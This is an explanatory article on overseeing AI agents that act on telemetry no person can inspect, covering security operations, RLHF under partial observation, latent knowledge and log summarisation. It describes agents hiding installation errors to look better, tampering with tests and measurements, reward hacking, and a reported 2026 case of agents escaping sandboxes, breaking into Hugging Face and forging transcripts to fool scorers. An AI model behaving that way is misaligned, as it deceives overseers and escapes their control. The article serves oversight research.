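# Overseeing AI agents that act on data no person can inspect

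## What the overseer cannot see, and why

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions rather than only giving answers, as a chatbot does. Some agents work with material that people can read, such as letters or program code. Others act on network records, system logs, sensor readings or the combined state of many robots, which no person can take in as the agent does. A human overseer must still answer for what the agent does. The overseer judges the agent, corrects it and stops it if necessary, usually based on something a computer has worked out from the data.

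*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as part of a system with four components: the model, the "harness" (the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that gives it authority. The amount of authority varies a great deal. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and computer services, describes a range from assistants that can only look things up to systems that keep making changes and checking the results themselves. The evidence is fairly strong for the assistants but much less complete for systems near the other end of the range, where an overseer matters most.

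*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. To do any of this well, a person needs some idea of what the system was responding to. An agent's raw observations are the data it acts on, before anything selects, condenses or translates them for a person. Many of them are telemetry, meaning measurements and event records that machines send automatically. A derived view is anything computed from raw observations for the overseer to read, such as a summary, an alarm or a chart.

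Two workplaces have long experience of this arrangement. In a security operations centre, or SOC, analysts watch an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how they compare telemetry from many tools, including network sensors and cloud logs. Software already automates parts of the work, but according to *AgentSOC* (2026) the analysts remain accountable for interpreting the context and for the final response. In a plant control room, operators follow the temperatures, pressures and flows of a refinery or power station on screens, adjust the process and respond to alarms. They cannot look inside the pipes, so they too depend on derived views.

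### Four reasons the data are out of reach

People may be unable to inspect raw observations because there are too many of them, they are in a form people can't read, they require a decision too quickly, or they are spread over many machines. These problems often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, doubling the number of analysts can double the number of records they read, but it doesn't help them read an encrypted message.

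The easiest reason to grasp is volume. *Handling Large-Scale Network Flow Records* (2025) describes one day of traffic at the edge of a university campus. A monitoring probe produced more than 14.3 million records, each covering one connection between two computers, from about 3,800 addresses on the campus side. A person who spent one second on each record, without stopping, would need about five and a half months to finish. Each record has more than a hundred features, so one second is far too little. Larger organisations collect far more. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says the company processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, though Microsoft decides what counts as a signal.

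The form of the data is a separate obstacle, even with only ten records. Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017), in *Unified Host and Network Data Set*, released about 90 days of records from the network of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Each connection record has eleven fields: the start time, the duration, the two devices, a protocol number, the two ports (numbers that direct traffic to a particular program), and the packets and bytes that each side sent. None of the fields contains what the devices exchanged. Encryption often hides the contents even from someone who captures the full traffic, so a classifier has to rely on headers, timing and similar traces, as *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) explains.

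Software can still use patterns in such traces to sort the traffic by application, often with very high scores. But the patterns may be accidents of how someone collected the data. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training data and the test data. Going from none to all raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points. When they hid addresses, ports and other identifiers, the same change raised it by only about 8 points, so much of the apparent skill came from recognising particular computers. One leading model, YaTC, scored 78.3 out of 100 on a standard dataset when the researchers split the connections between training and test data at random, and 23.2 when no computer had started connections in both.

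Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, found a similar problem in a widely used dataset of encrypted traffic. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of ports and protocol occurred with no other application, so a classifier could often name the application without learning how it behaves. A person checking an image classifier would soon notice if every cow in the photographs stood on grass, but nobody notices the equivalent by glancing at packets. Cherepanov and colleagues write that such cues may be found only through detailed analysis of the dataset, or through tools that show which parts of the input a model used.

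Particle physics provides an extreme case of data arriving too fast for a person to inspect. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two algorithms that help decide which collisions a detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, should keep. Collisions arrive at a rate of 40 million a second, and the first stage of selection has a few microseconds for each decision. One of the algorithms scores the energy deposits in the detector before any other software has reconstructed particles from them, so the form of the data is also a barrier. In 2024 the two algorithms selected more than four billion events. They are hardly agents in the full sense, since they only pick out events to keep. But nobody could approve their decisions one at a time, and events that the first stage rejects are permanently lost.

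Speed usually limits oversight less than it does at CERN. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it fails. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such attacks, reports that its systems stopped 18.2 million of them without human intervention between July and September, or one every 0.44 seconds. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes, and most were over long before an analyst could have seen the alert. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) describes record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds. An analyst can't approve the defence beforehand, but can still go through whatever logs remain the next morning.

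Dispersal is perhaps the least obvious of the four, because each piece of evidence may be readable on its own. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes attackers who guessed passwords through a network of hijacked devices, mostly routers in homes and small offices. About 8,000 devices were active at any time, and roughly a fifth of them were trying passwords. In about 80% of cases, the network made only one sign-in attempt per account per day. A single failed attempt looks like an employee's typing mistake, so the attack becomes visible only when someone compares the attempts.

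One search Microsoft recommends groups four hours of failed sign-ins by internet provider and lists a provider when the failures involve at least 100 accounts, 25 addresses and five countries. The result is a derived view that leaves out anything below the thresholds someone chose, such as an attack on 99 accounts. Data from different systems also needs to be combined. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) warns that attack patterns can remain invisible when defenders analyse telemetry from email, cloud services, networks and user accounts separately.

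Turcotte and colleagues found that several routers might each report the same connection, at different times and with details that did not quite match. They wrote software to merge the reports, but about 70% of the merged records still showed traffic in only one direction, largely because of how the laboratory had set up its sensors. Teams of robots raise the same difficulty, since no single robot's log shows what the whole team is doing.

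### Machine H

A hypothetical agent guards a company's network of 5,000 machines. It monitors 100 million connection records a day and can cut any machine off from the network. At one second a record, one person reading without breaks would need about 3.2 years to get through a day's data. To keep up, the company would need nearly 1,160 people reading around the clock.

The agent cuts off a machine, H, because 360 records show that H contacted the same outside address every minute for six hours. Either malware on H is reporting to whoever controls it, or someone has just installed a program that checks for updates every minute. An installation record on another system would show which, but the agent has not checked it.

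The details of the example above are made up, but the proportions are realistic. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 75 billion connections from two universities over ten months, or about 125 million a day for each. It looks for "beaconing", the regular contact that infected machines make with their controllers. Harmless software produces similar regular traffic. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016), a search for beaconing among 130,000 devices on a corporate network, gives update checks as a legitimate example and uses eight filtering steps to separate out the malicious cases. On the two campuses, Zhang and colleagues found more than 15,000 outside names a day with periodic traffic, from which their system passed about ten cases to analysts.

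The agent's power to cut off a machine is also realistic. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes an agent that can isolate a machine, block an address or disable an account, and each of these actions can interrupt a business. In that design, a language model writes the queries and drafts the reports, while a separately trained component chooses the action. An overseer would therefore be reading a report written by a component that had not made the decision.

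The overseer could read all 360 records in six minutes, confirm that H contacted the address every minute, and still not know whether the agent was right, because malware and an update check would leave the same records. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable when evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it. Here that evidence is the installation record, provided the agent neither writes it nor can change it.

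### Two neighbouring problems

Much research on supervising AI deals with work that is too difficult for the supervisor, such as a long mathematical proof or a program change with a subtle flaw. The person reviewing that work can open the same files the model used and, with enough skill and time, follow every step. In the case of Machine H, by contrast, it isn't hard to understand the question of whether a program was installed that morning, and the overseer may well be a better analyst than the agent. But she doesn't have the evidence in a form and quantity she can use.

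Other researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Cherepanov and colleagues, for example, have used methods that highlight the parts of a network packet that most influenced a classifier. Suppose a perfect tool of this kind showed that the agent cut off H because of 360 evenly spaced contacts. The overseer would then know exactly why the agent acted, but not whether H had malware. The installation record would answer that question even if no one could explain the model. Explanations can help in cases like the traffic classifiers, where they can reveal that a model relies on an accident in its training data. They help little when a model has good reasons for its conclusion but the conclusion is still wrong.

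### Oversight as a matter of quantity

An overseer can judge many of the agent's actions when she takes them one at a time. Given an hour and access to the right systems, a competent analyst could find out why machine H behaved as it did. She could do the same for any other machine, but she doesn't have time to do it for all of them. On this view, oversight depends largely on how well a person can judge each action in the time available, and on how many actions no one judges.

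Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full check takes half an hour and the agent cuts off 40 machines a day. Three analysts could manage those 20 hours of work. But the agent also leaves 4,960 machines connected, and any one of those decisions may be a missed intrusion. Checking them as thoroughly would take 2,480 hours a day, or 310 people on eight-hour shifts. There is also the record of the agent's plans, tool use and exchanges to read, which Mitchell and colleagues point out is dense, scattered over several components, and grows faster than people can review it. A check can also come too late. If the analyst correctly clears H after two days, H's user has still lost two days of work.

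The quantitative view fits volume and dispersal well. It fits form less well, because an overseer cannot read an encrypted message however long they spend on it, and it does not fit at all where the record that would settle the question no longer exists. Where a check is possible but takes a lot of work, there are four main ways to reduce that work. A summary condenses the records into a short text meant to keep what matters, such as H's regular contact with one address. An anomaly flag marks data that match a suspicious pattern or depart from the usual one, so that the overseer looks at H before the other 4,999 machines. A checkable claim is a statement specific enough for named records to show it true or false, such as that nobody installed new software on H that day. Adversarial critique has a second AI look for errors in the first one's conclusion, and a good critic in this case would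 request the installation record.

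## How judging from a partial view rewards the wrong behaviour

With any of these methods, an overseer judges the agent on less than the full data. Her judgement may also affect what the agent does in future. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of an agent's attempts at a task and pick the better one. Software learns from many such choices to predict which attempts people will prefer, and training then changes the agent so that it scores well on that prediction. Developers have used RLHF or variants of it on the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If the people comparing attempts see only a derived view, training rewards whatever makes that view look good.

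In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically when judging from a partial view rewards the wrong behaviour. They mention an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which people misread as grasping because the two looked much the same on the screen.

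### Events, observations and beliefs

The model represents the true course of events as a sequence of states of the world, one for each step. The agent sees these states in full, but the overseer sees only the output of an observation function, such as lines in a log. Two different states can produce the same line. From what she sees, the overseer forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it.

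Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is by the overseer's own standards. The true return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards. She can't calculate it, because she doesn't know which course of events took place, so she averages over the possibilities. If s is what really happened and O(s) is what she sees of it, the return she believes in is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

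where G is the true return, B is her belief, and the sum covers every course of events s′. She is never confused about what she wants, only about what happened.

When the overseer compares two attempts, the chance that she picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the believed return of the first minus that of the second, and β measures how consistently she chooses. If she saw everything, her choices would reveal the true difference in return between any two attempts, and with enough choices training could find the best behaviour. With a partial view, her choices reveal differences in believed return instead.

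A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. Its true value, J, is the average true return over everything that might happen under the policy, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average believed return. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest apparent value, provided each state always produces the same observation. The two values would be equal if the overseer knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, since she could then work out the average return without looking at the log, but she would also have little reason to watch the agent.

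### Installing software with only a log to go by

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. The drivers always install correctly when the agent starts with them, but the CUDA installation may fail. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not the agent discards error messages. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

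The drivers alone are worth 1 point to the overseer, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because she dislikes concealment.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An overseer who sees only the drivers in the log then thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing them or hid a failed CUDA installation. She values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. She would have valued a log with a visible error message at −4, so hiding the error makes a failure look better. This is the "even odds" case in the table. In the "long odds" case, CUDA installs one time in ten, and the overseer is 90% sure that a log with only the drivers means a hidden failure.

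| After the drivers, the agent | True value, even odds | Apparent value, even odds | True value, long odds | Apparent value, long odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At even odds, normal logging is best, but RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. To prevent this, the overseer's confidence that a silent log means a hidden failure would have to exceed 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for concealment. This threshold is 83% when the penalty is 1 point and 50% when it is 5 points, because a larger penalty makes each suspicious log count more heavily against the agent.

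A very suspicious overseer can also reward the wrong behaviour, as the long-odds case shows. Stopping is the right decision there, but the overseer marks it down heavily because it looks like a concealed failure. RLHF instead selects the openly logged attempt, which fails nine times out of ten, because the log at least shows that the agent hid nothing. Once the CUDA installation fails more than two-thirds of the time, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose correctly. Stopping always produces the suspicious log, whereas an attempt with errors discarded produces it only when the installation fails, so the attempt always looks better than stopping.

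### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name each of these failures. They first define two errors for any course of events. The overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed return, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each error over everything that might happen under a policy gives E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation.

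A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and its apparent value, J_obs, are both higher. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and its true value, J, are both lower. At even odds, discarding errors shows deceptive inflation relative to normal logging, because its E⁺ is 1.5 against zero and its apparent value is 4.5 against 3.5. At long odds, the openly logged attempt shows overjustification relative to stopping, because its E⁻ is zero against 5.4 and its true value is −2.5 against 1.

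"Deceptive" here describes a pattern of results, and the definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or have an internal model of the overseer. Overjustification can be harder to recognise as a fault, because the overseer ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An agent guarding machine H might leave an infected machine connected for another hour to collect more of the evidence that analysts like to see in a report.

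The central theorem compares a policy that RLHF selects with a truly best policy, again assuming that each state always produces the same observation. If the selected policy isn't truly best, and RLHF wouldn't select the truly best one, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals E⁺ minus E⁻. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher or its E⁻ lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower true value is overjustification.

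The argument uses only this subtraction, so it holds whatever the overseer believes. It would also hold if a company did no training and kept whichever of five agents its analysts rated highest, as long as their ratings matched the agents' average apparent value. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss or how often it occurs, and at even odds a sufficiently suspicious overseer would avoid the loss altogether. Overestimation alone also doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the best policy looks better than it is, and others where a poor policy looks worse than it is.

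They also tested the example by training agents on choices from a simulated overseer with fixed beliefs. The agents switched from discarding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicted. This checks the algebra, but it can't show how real people respond to logs. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite other work, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024. Their own model makes favourable assumptions about both the overseer and the agent. It assumes that she weighs probabilities correctly, and it leaves out agents that tell her directly what they have done, although many security agents write their own reports.

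### When knowing the blind spots is enough

Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF treats the overseer's choices as if she had seen everything. With an exact model of what she sees and what she believes when she sees it, the training software could infer the true return from her choices in some tasks but not others.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy installed without errors or that the agent skipped it. Skipping NumPy is worth 1 point, and installing it successfully with normal logging is worth 6. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which proves the success but takes a point off the overseer's score because she doesn't want to read the extra output.

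Suppose a NumPy installation succeeds half the time, and the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log means the installation succeeded. She values the silent log at 5.5, so ordinary RLHF selects a policy that skips NumPy and leaves her to believe that it was probably installed. If she is only 10% sure, RLHF selects a policy that logs in detail.

Software that takes the 90% into account can do better. Some logs in this example show exactly what happened, and from these it can calculate that skipping NumPy is worth 1. It compares an immediate failure with doing nothing to find the penalty for a failure, then adds that penalty to the value of installing Python and failing at NumPy. The overseer values the silent log at 5.5, which is one-tenth of 1 plus nine-tenths of the value of a quiet success, so a quiet success must be worth 6.

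The CUDA example doesn't allow this. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices reveal only the average of their values, which is 11. Both are worth 11 in the example, but her choices would be the same if success with errors discarded were worth 111 and success with normal logging were worth −89. More comparisons don't help, because no other log separates the two cases. If the software inferred 111 and −89, it would train the agent to discard errors every time.

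Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown about the true return the ambiguity. It contains every change to the true return that could come from giving the states different rewards and that averages to zero under the overseer's belief, whatever she sees. If zero is the only such change, her choices determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise her feedback contains too little information to determine the return, whatever software is used to learn from it. In the CUDA example, a log showing the commands the agent ran as well as their output would remove the ambiguity.

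In four simulated tests where ordinary RLHF chose wrongly, software that allowed for the overseer's beliefs chose correctly in three. In the fourth it still discarded errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about what the overseer believes cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But these examples have only a handful of possible logs. With 100 million connection records a day, nobody could write down what an analyst would believe after each possible set of observations, and analysts don't form beliefs in that much detail. One alternative is to investigate a few cases fully and combine the results with quicker judgements of the rest.

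### Asking the agent what happened

The overseer could also question the agent, which saw things the overseer didn't. The difficulty is getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world when people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". "Knowledge" here means information in the model's internal activity, whether or not it appears in anything the model writes.

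Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions such as whether machine H has malware, using 10,000 past incidents in which analysts established the truth from logs. The model could get full marks either by reporting what its own processing of the network data indicates or by predicting what an analyst would conclude from the logs. Both methods give the same answers on these incidents because the analysts were right about all of them.

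Suppose malware on machine H deletes its own entries from the logs. An analyst reading the logs would conclude that H was clean. The timing of H's traffic might still reveal the malware, but no analyst reads it. A model that reports its own findings would classify H as infected. If the model instead predicts the analyst's conclusion, it would classify H as clean, even if its internal activity contained evidence of the infection.

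More incidents of the same kind don't help, since both methods give the right answer on all of them. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If analysts had wrongly marked 200 infected machines as clean, a model that predicted their conclusions would score better on those 200 than one that reported the truth. This is the same incentive as in the CUDA example, with the agent's answer in place of the log. Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved, and add that even an honest report could be hard to obtain because the model may represent the world in terms that don't translate easily into human ones.

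Questioning the model can help only where it has information that the overseer lacks. If a temperature sensor sticks at a normal reading and the model has no other evidence, there is no latent knowledge to elicit, and the model and the overseer are wrong for the same reason.

### Measurements that agree and are wrong

The problem is harder when the agent itself changes the readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. It gives the example of a programming model that is supposed to fix a program but instead alters the tests so that they pass.

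Researchers built four datasets to test whether software can detect when measurements are positive but the desired result did not occur. Each case has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In "trusted" cases the measurements always match the truth, as they might in situations simple enough for people to follow, but in "untrusted" cases they may not. A case where every measurement is positive is called a real positive if the desired result occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detector must tell these apart without seeing the true answers for any untrusted case.

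| Dataset | What should be true | Measurements | How detection went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after several pieces of code have run | Its shine, its hardness and a printed list of the contents | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best method was far from perfect |
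| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features that rewriting should add if it does | The best method clearly beat the simple ones but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A short program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method closed much of the gap to the ceiling |

The detection methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may need to represent both the true result and any interference with the readings. Most methods then add a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. One probe learns to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree, in the hope that the same internal signs will appear when tampering has succeeded completely. Another checks whether a positive case differs from the trusted ones. A third is applied after removing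 the information about whether all the measurements are positive, so it has to use other information. Exclusion fine-tuning doesn't use a probe and instead leaves some untrusted cases out of one part of the training.

Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers. On the stories, some methods did worse than guessing, including probes trained only on trusted cases, which scored well below 0.5 and so tended to rank the fakes higher. On the diamonds, they describe the four better methods as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another, so we can safely conclude only that these methods beat the simple ones.

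Results differed between datasets partly because the models predicted some measurements better than others. On a similar scale from 0.5 to 1, they scored 0.97 for the diamonds, 0.92 for the stories, 0.84 for text properties and 0.77 for the programs. A model that can't predict a test result is unlikely to contain much information about why the test passed.

These benchmarks are old, and their models were small even for the time, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The tampering was also artificial, because the researchers built the mismatches into the data instead of training an agent that produced them. The results show that signs of tampering can exist inside a model and that a probe can sometimes find them, but not that a capable agent doing its own tampering would leave similar signs.

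Goodfire's more recent *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire built probes that detect the signal while the model is working. The company sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is closer to the practical problem than work on diamonds in a simulated vault.

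Agents have also falsified records outside the laboratory datasets. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research, who had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The agents expected a scorer to read the transcripts and had researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found that agents had successfully forged parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the forgeries it found were small, but it may have missed better ones, so 7% is a minimum.

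### Why several sensors help, and when they don't

Extra sensors are the obvious defence against a false reading. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reports "safe" in one of every 100 dangerous cases, and their errors are independent. All three will be wrong in about one dangerous case in a million. If only two are wrong, the third will disagree with them, which gives the overseer a reason to look further.

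Suppose all three sensors send their readings through one server, and once in 1,000 cases a fault or an intruder makes the server report "safe" for all of them. The combined error rate rises to about one in 1,000. Ten more sensors on the same server would barely change it, because these server failures now account for nearly all the errors.

The vault dataset contains both kinds of case. In one fake positive, the diamond is gone, but the code leaves behind a rock that is just as hard and separately rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents. That takes three changes, and if any of them had failed, the measurements would have disagreed. Other pieces of code replace the whole vault with an imitation, or alter the basic Python functions that the measurements use. A single such change can affect several readings at once and leave them in agreement.

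Disagreement between readings is also ambiguous. At Los Alamos, Turcotte and colleagues found that routers recorded the same connection differently for ordinary technical reasons. An overseer who sees conflicting readings knows that at least one is wrong, but not whether anyone altered it. When the readings agree, their value depends on how hard it would be to change them all. For machine H, three logs that the agent can edit give little more protection than one, but an installation record that the agent can't edit is a real check.

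Overseers can also try to learn what an agent observed from the reasoning it writes down as it works or from its internal activity. In late 2026, written reasoning is becoming less dependable, and tools for reading internal activity aren't ready to replace it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were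 also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the same trend as one reason his team at Anthropic now puts more effort into inspecting internal activity directly. One of the team's tools, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model had taken a situation to be a test without saying so. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools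 reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

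## Summaries of logs and telemetry

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's written reasoning or internal activity can still read a summary of the data the agent acted on. A language model can turn log lines into shorter, ordinary prose. But a day of telemetry is far longer than the amount of text a model can take in at once (its context window), so summarising software works in stages.

### From log lines to one page

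Most systems start by parsing, which separates the fixed part of each log line from the part that varies. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on applying language models to logs, gives the example of "Jetty bound to port 62267" and "Jetty bound to port 62258". A parser reduces both to one template with a blank for the port and lists the port numbers separately. Software can then report that an event happened 4,000 times instead of printing 4,000 lines.

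Parsing alone can lose information. If a parser treats every number as a variable, it merges error codes that mean different things. A few templates usually account for most of a log, and a parser that relies on frequency may file a rare line under a common template. As *LLM4Log* points out, rare lines may be crucial for diagnosis, since they include the lines programs write when something fails.

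The software next splits the records into batches that fit the model's context window, and the model summarises each batch. The model then summarises the summaries, and repeats this until the result is short enough to read. This method is called hierarchical summarisation. *KRONE* (2026), a system that looks for anomalies in logs, uses it to build descriptions of long sequences of events from descriptions of shorter ones.

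The same method can help people review what AI systems do. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic began using it after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. The software summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) long, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries into a report, usually about a single user. A request to click a button might be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and someone may need to look at many requests together to tell which.

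### Omission, invention and distortion

A summary can go wrong in three ways. An omission leaves out something in the records that matters to the decision. In a summary about machine H, leaving out the installation of an update program would be an omission. An invention is a statement with no basis in the records, such as a claim that H sent out customer files. AI researchers usually call this a hallucination. A distortion misrepresents real records, for instance by reversing the order of two events or turning a suspicion into a fact. It would be a distortion to state that H contacted a known malicious address when the records show only an unfamiliar one.

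Omissions are harder to find than inventions or distortions. The overseer can check for inventions and distortions by picking a sentence in the summary that seems odd, or choosing one at random, and comparing it with the records. To find an omission, she would have to search the records herself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Any summary also leaves out almost everything in the records, so an omission is an error only if the missing item would have changed her decision.

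A report can omit much of an attack and still pass a line-by-line check. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on logs from an exercise in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. They first went through the logs exhaustively and listed 26 steps in the attack. They then had the models list the steps with times, instead of writing a narrative, so that they could match each entry against their own list. Every step that any model reported was real, so an overseer who checked the worst model's report line by line would have found nothing wrong. But that model found only 12 of the 26 steps, including 2 of the 11 in the busiest five minutes, while the best two models found 25.

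*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the last step of investigating real incidents, summarising the findings for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. The study, mostly by researchers at Google, involved 18 security analysts and 50 incidents. Working alone, the models left out critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. Some summaries may have had both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one. Analysts who worked with the models needed less effort and produced more readable and consistent summaries.

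Fifty incidents is a small sample, and the models are now old. The task was also easier in one respect than summarising raw telemetry, because the investigation was over and people had already worked out which records mattered. The gain in readability is useful, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a well-written summary is complete.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) classified 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security company, sent to GPT-4 during everyday work over ten months from May 2023. About 31% were about computer commands, typically what a particular command does. Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want help interpreting evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. They advise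 that tools show log excerpts rather than recommendations.

That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had less reason to ask it for a verdict. The participants were volunteers at a single company, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. The study also didn't measure whether the answers were right or led to better decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) adds direct observation from researchers who worked as analysts in a SOC while deploying an AI assistant there. Still, an overseer who reads a summary of 100 million records can't check it against the records the way an analyst can check GPT-4's explanation against the command she pasted in.

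### How losses compound

Suppose each summary covers 100 items. The 100 million records that machine H's guardian monitors in a day then produce a million summaries in the first round, 10,000 in the second, 100 in the third and one in the fourth. If each round keeps a decisive detail with probability 0.9, the detail reaches the overseer with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If her decision depends on two details from different parts of the data, such as H's connections and an installation record, the chance that both reach her is only about 0.43. For a single detail to reach her with probability 0.9, each round would have to keep it with probability 0.974.

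These figures assume that a detail's survival in one round doesn't affect its chances in the next. But the same model with the same instructions probably keeps the same kinds of detail each time. If nine in ten decisive details look alarming and always survive, while the tenth looks routine and always disappears in the first round, overall survival is 0.9 instead of 0.66. However, all the lost details are then ones that look routine, and a careful intruder would try to make the decisive details look routine. Overall survival could also be below 0.66, because later rounds may drop more details as each sentence has to cover more records.

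How the software splits the records matters as well. If it takes them in order of time, and they arrive evenly through the day, H's 360 contacts are spread out like this:

| Round | Summaries | Time each one covers | Most contacts by H in one summary | Chance a detail has survived so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.09 seconds | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.6 seconds | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 100 | 14.4 minutes | 15 | 0.73 |
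| 4 | 1 | 24 hours | 360 | 0.66 |

Each summary in the first two rounds covers at most one contact. A single connection is unremarkable, so a sensible summariser would drop it, and the regular pattern would never appear. For this kind of detail, 0.9 is far too high.

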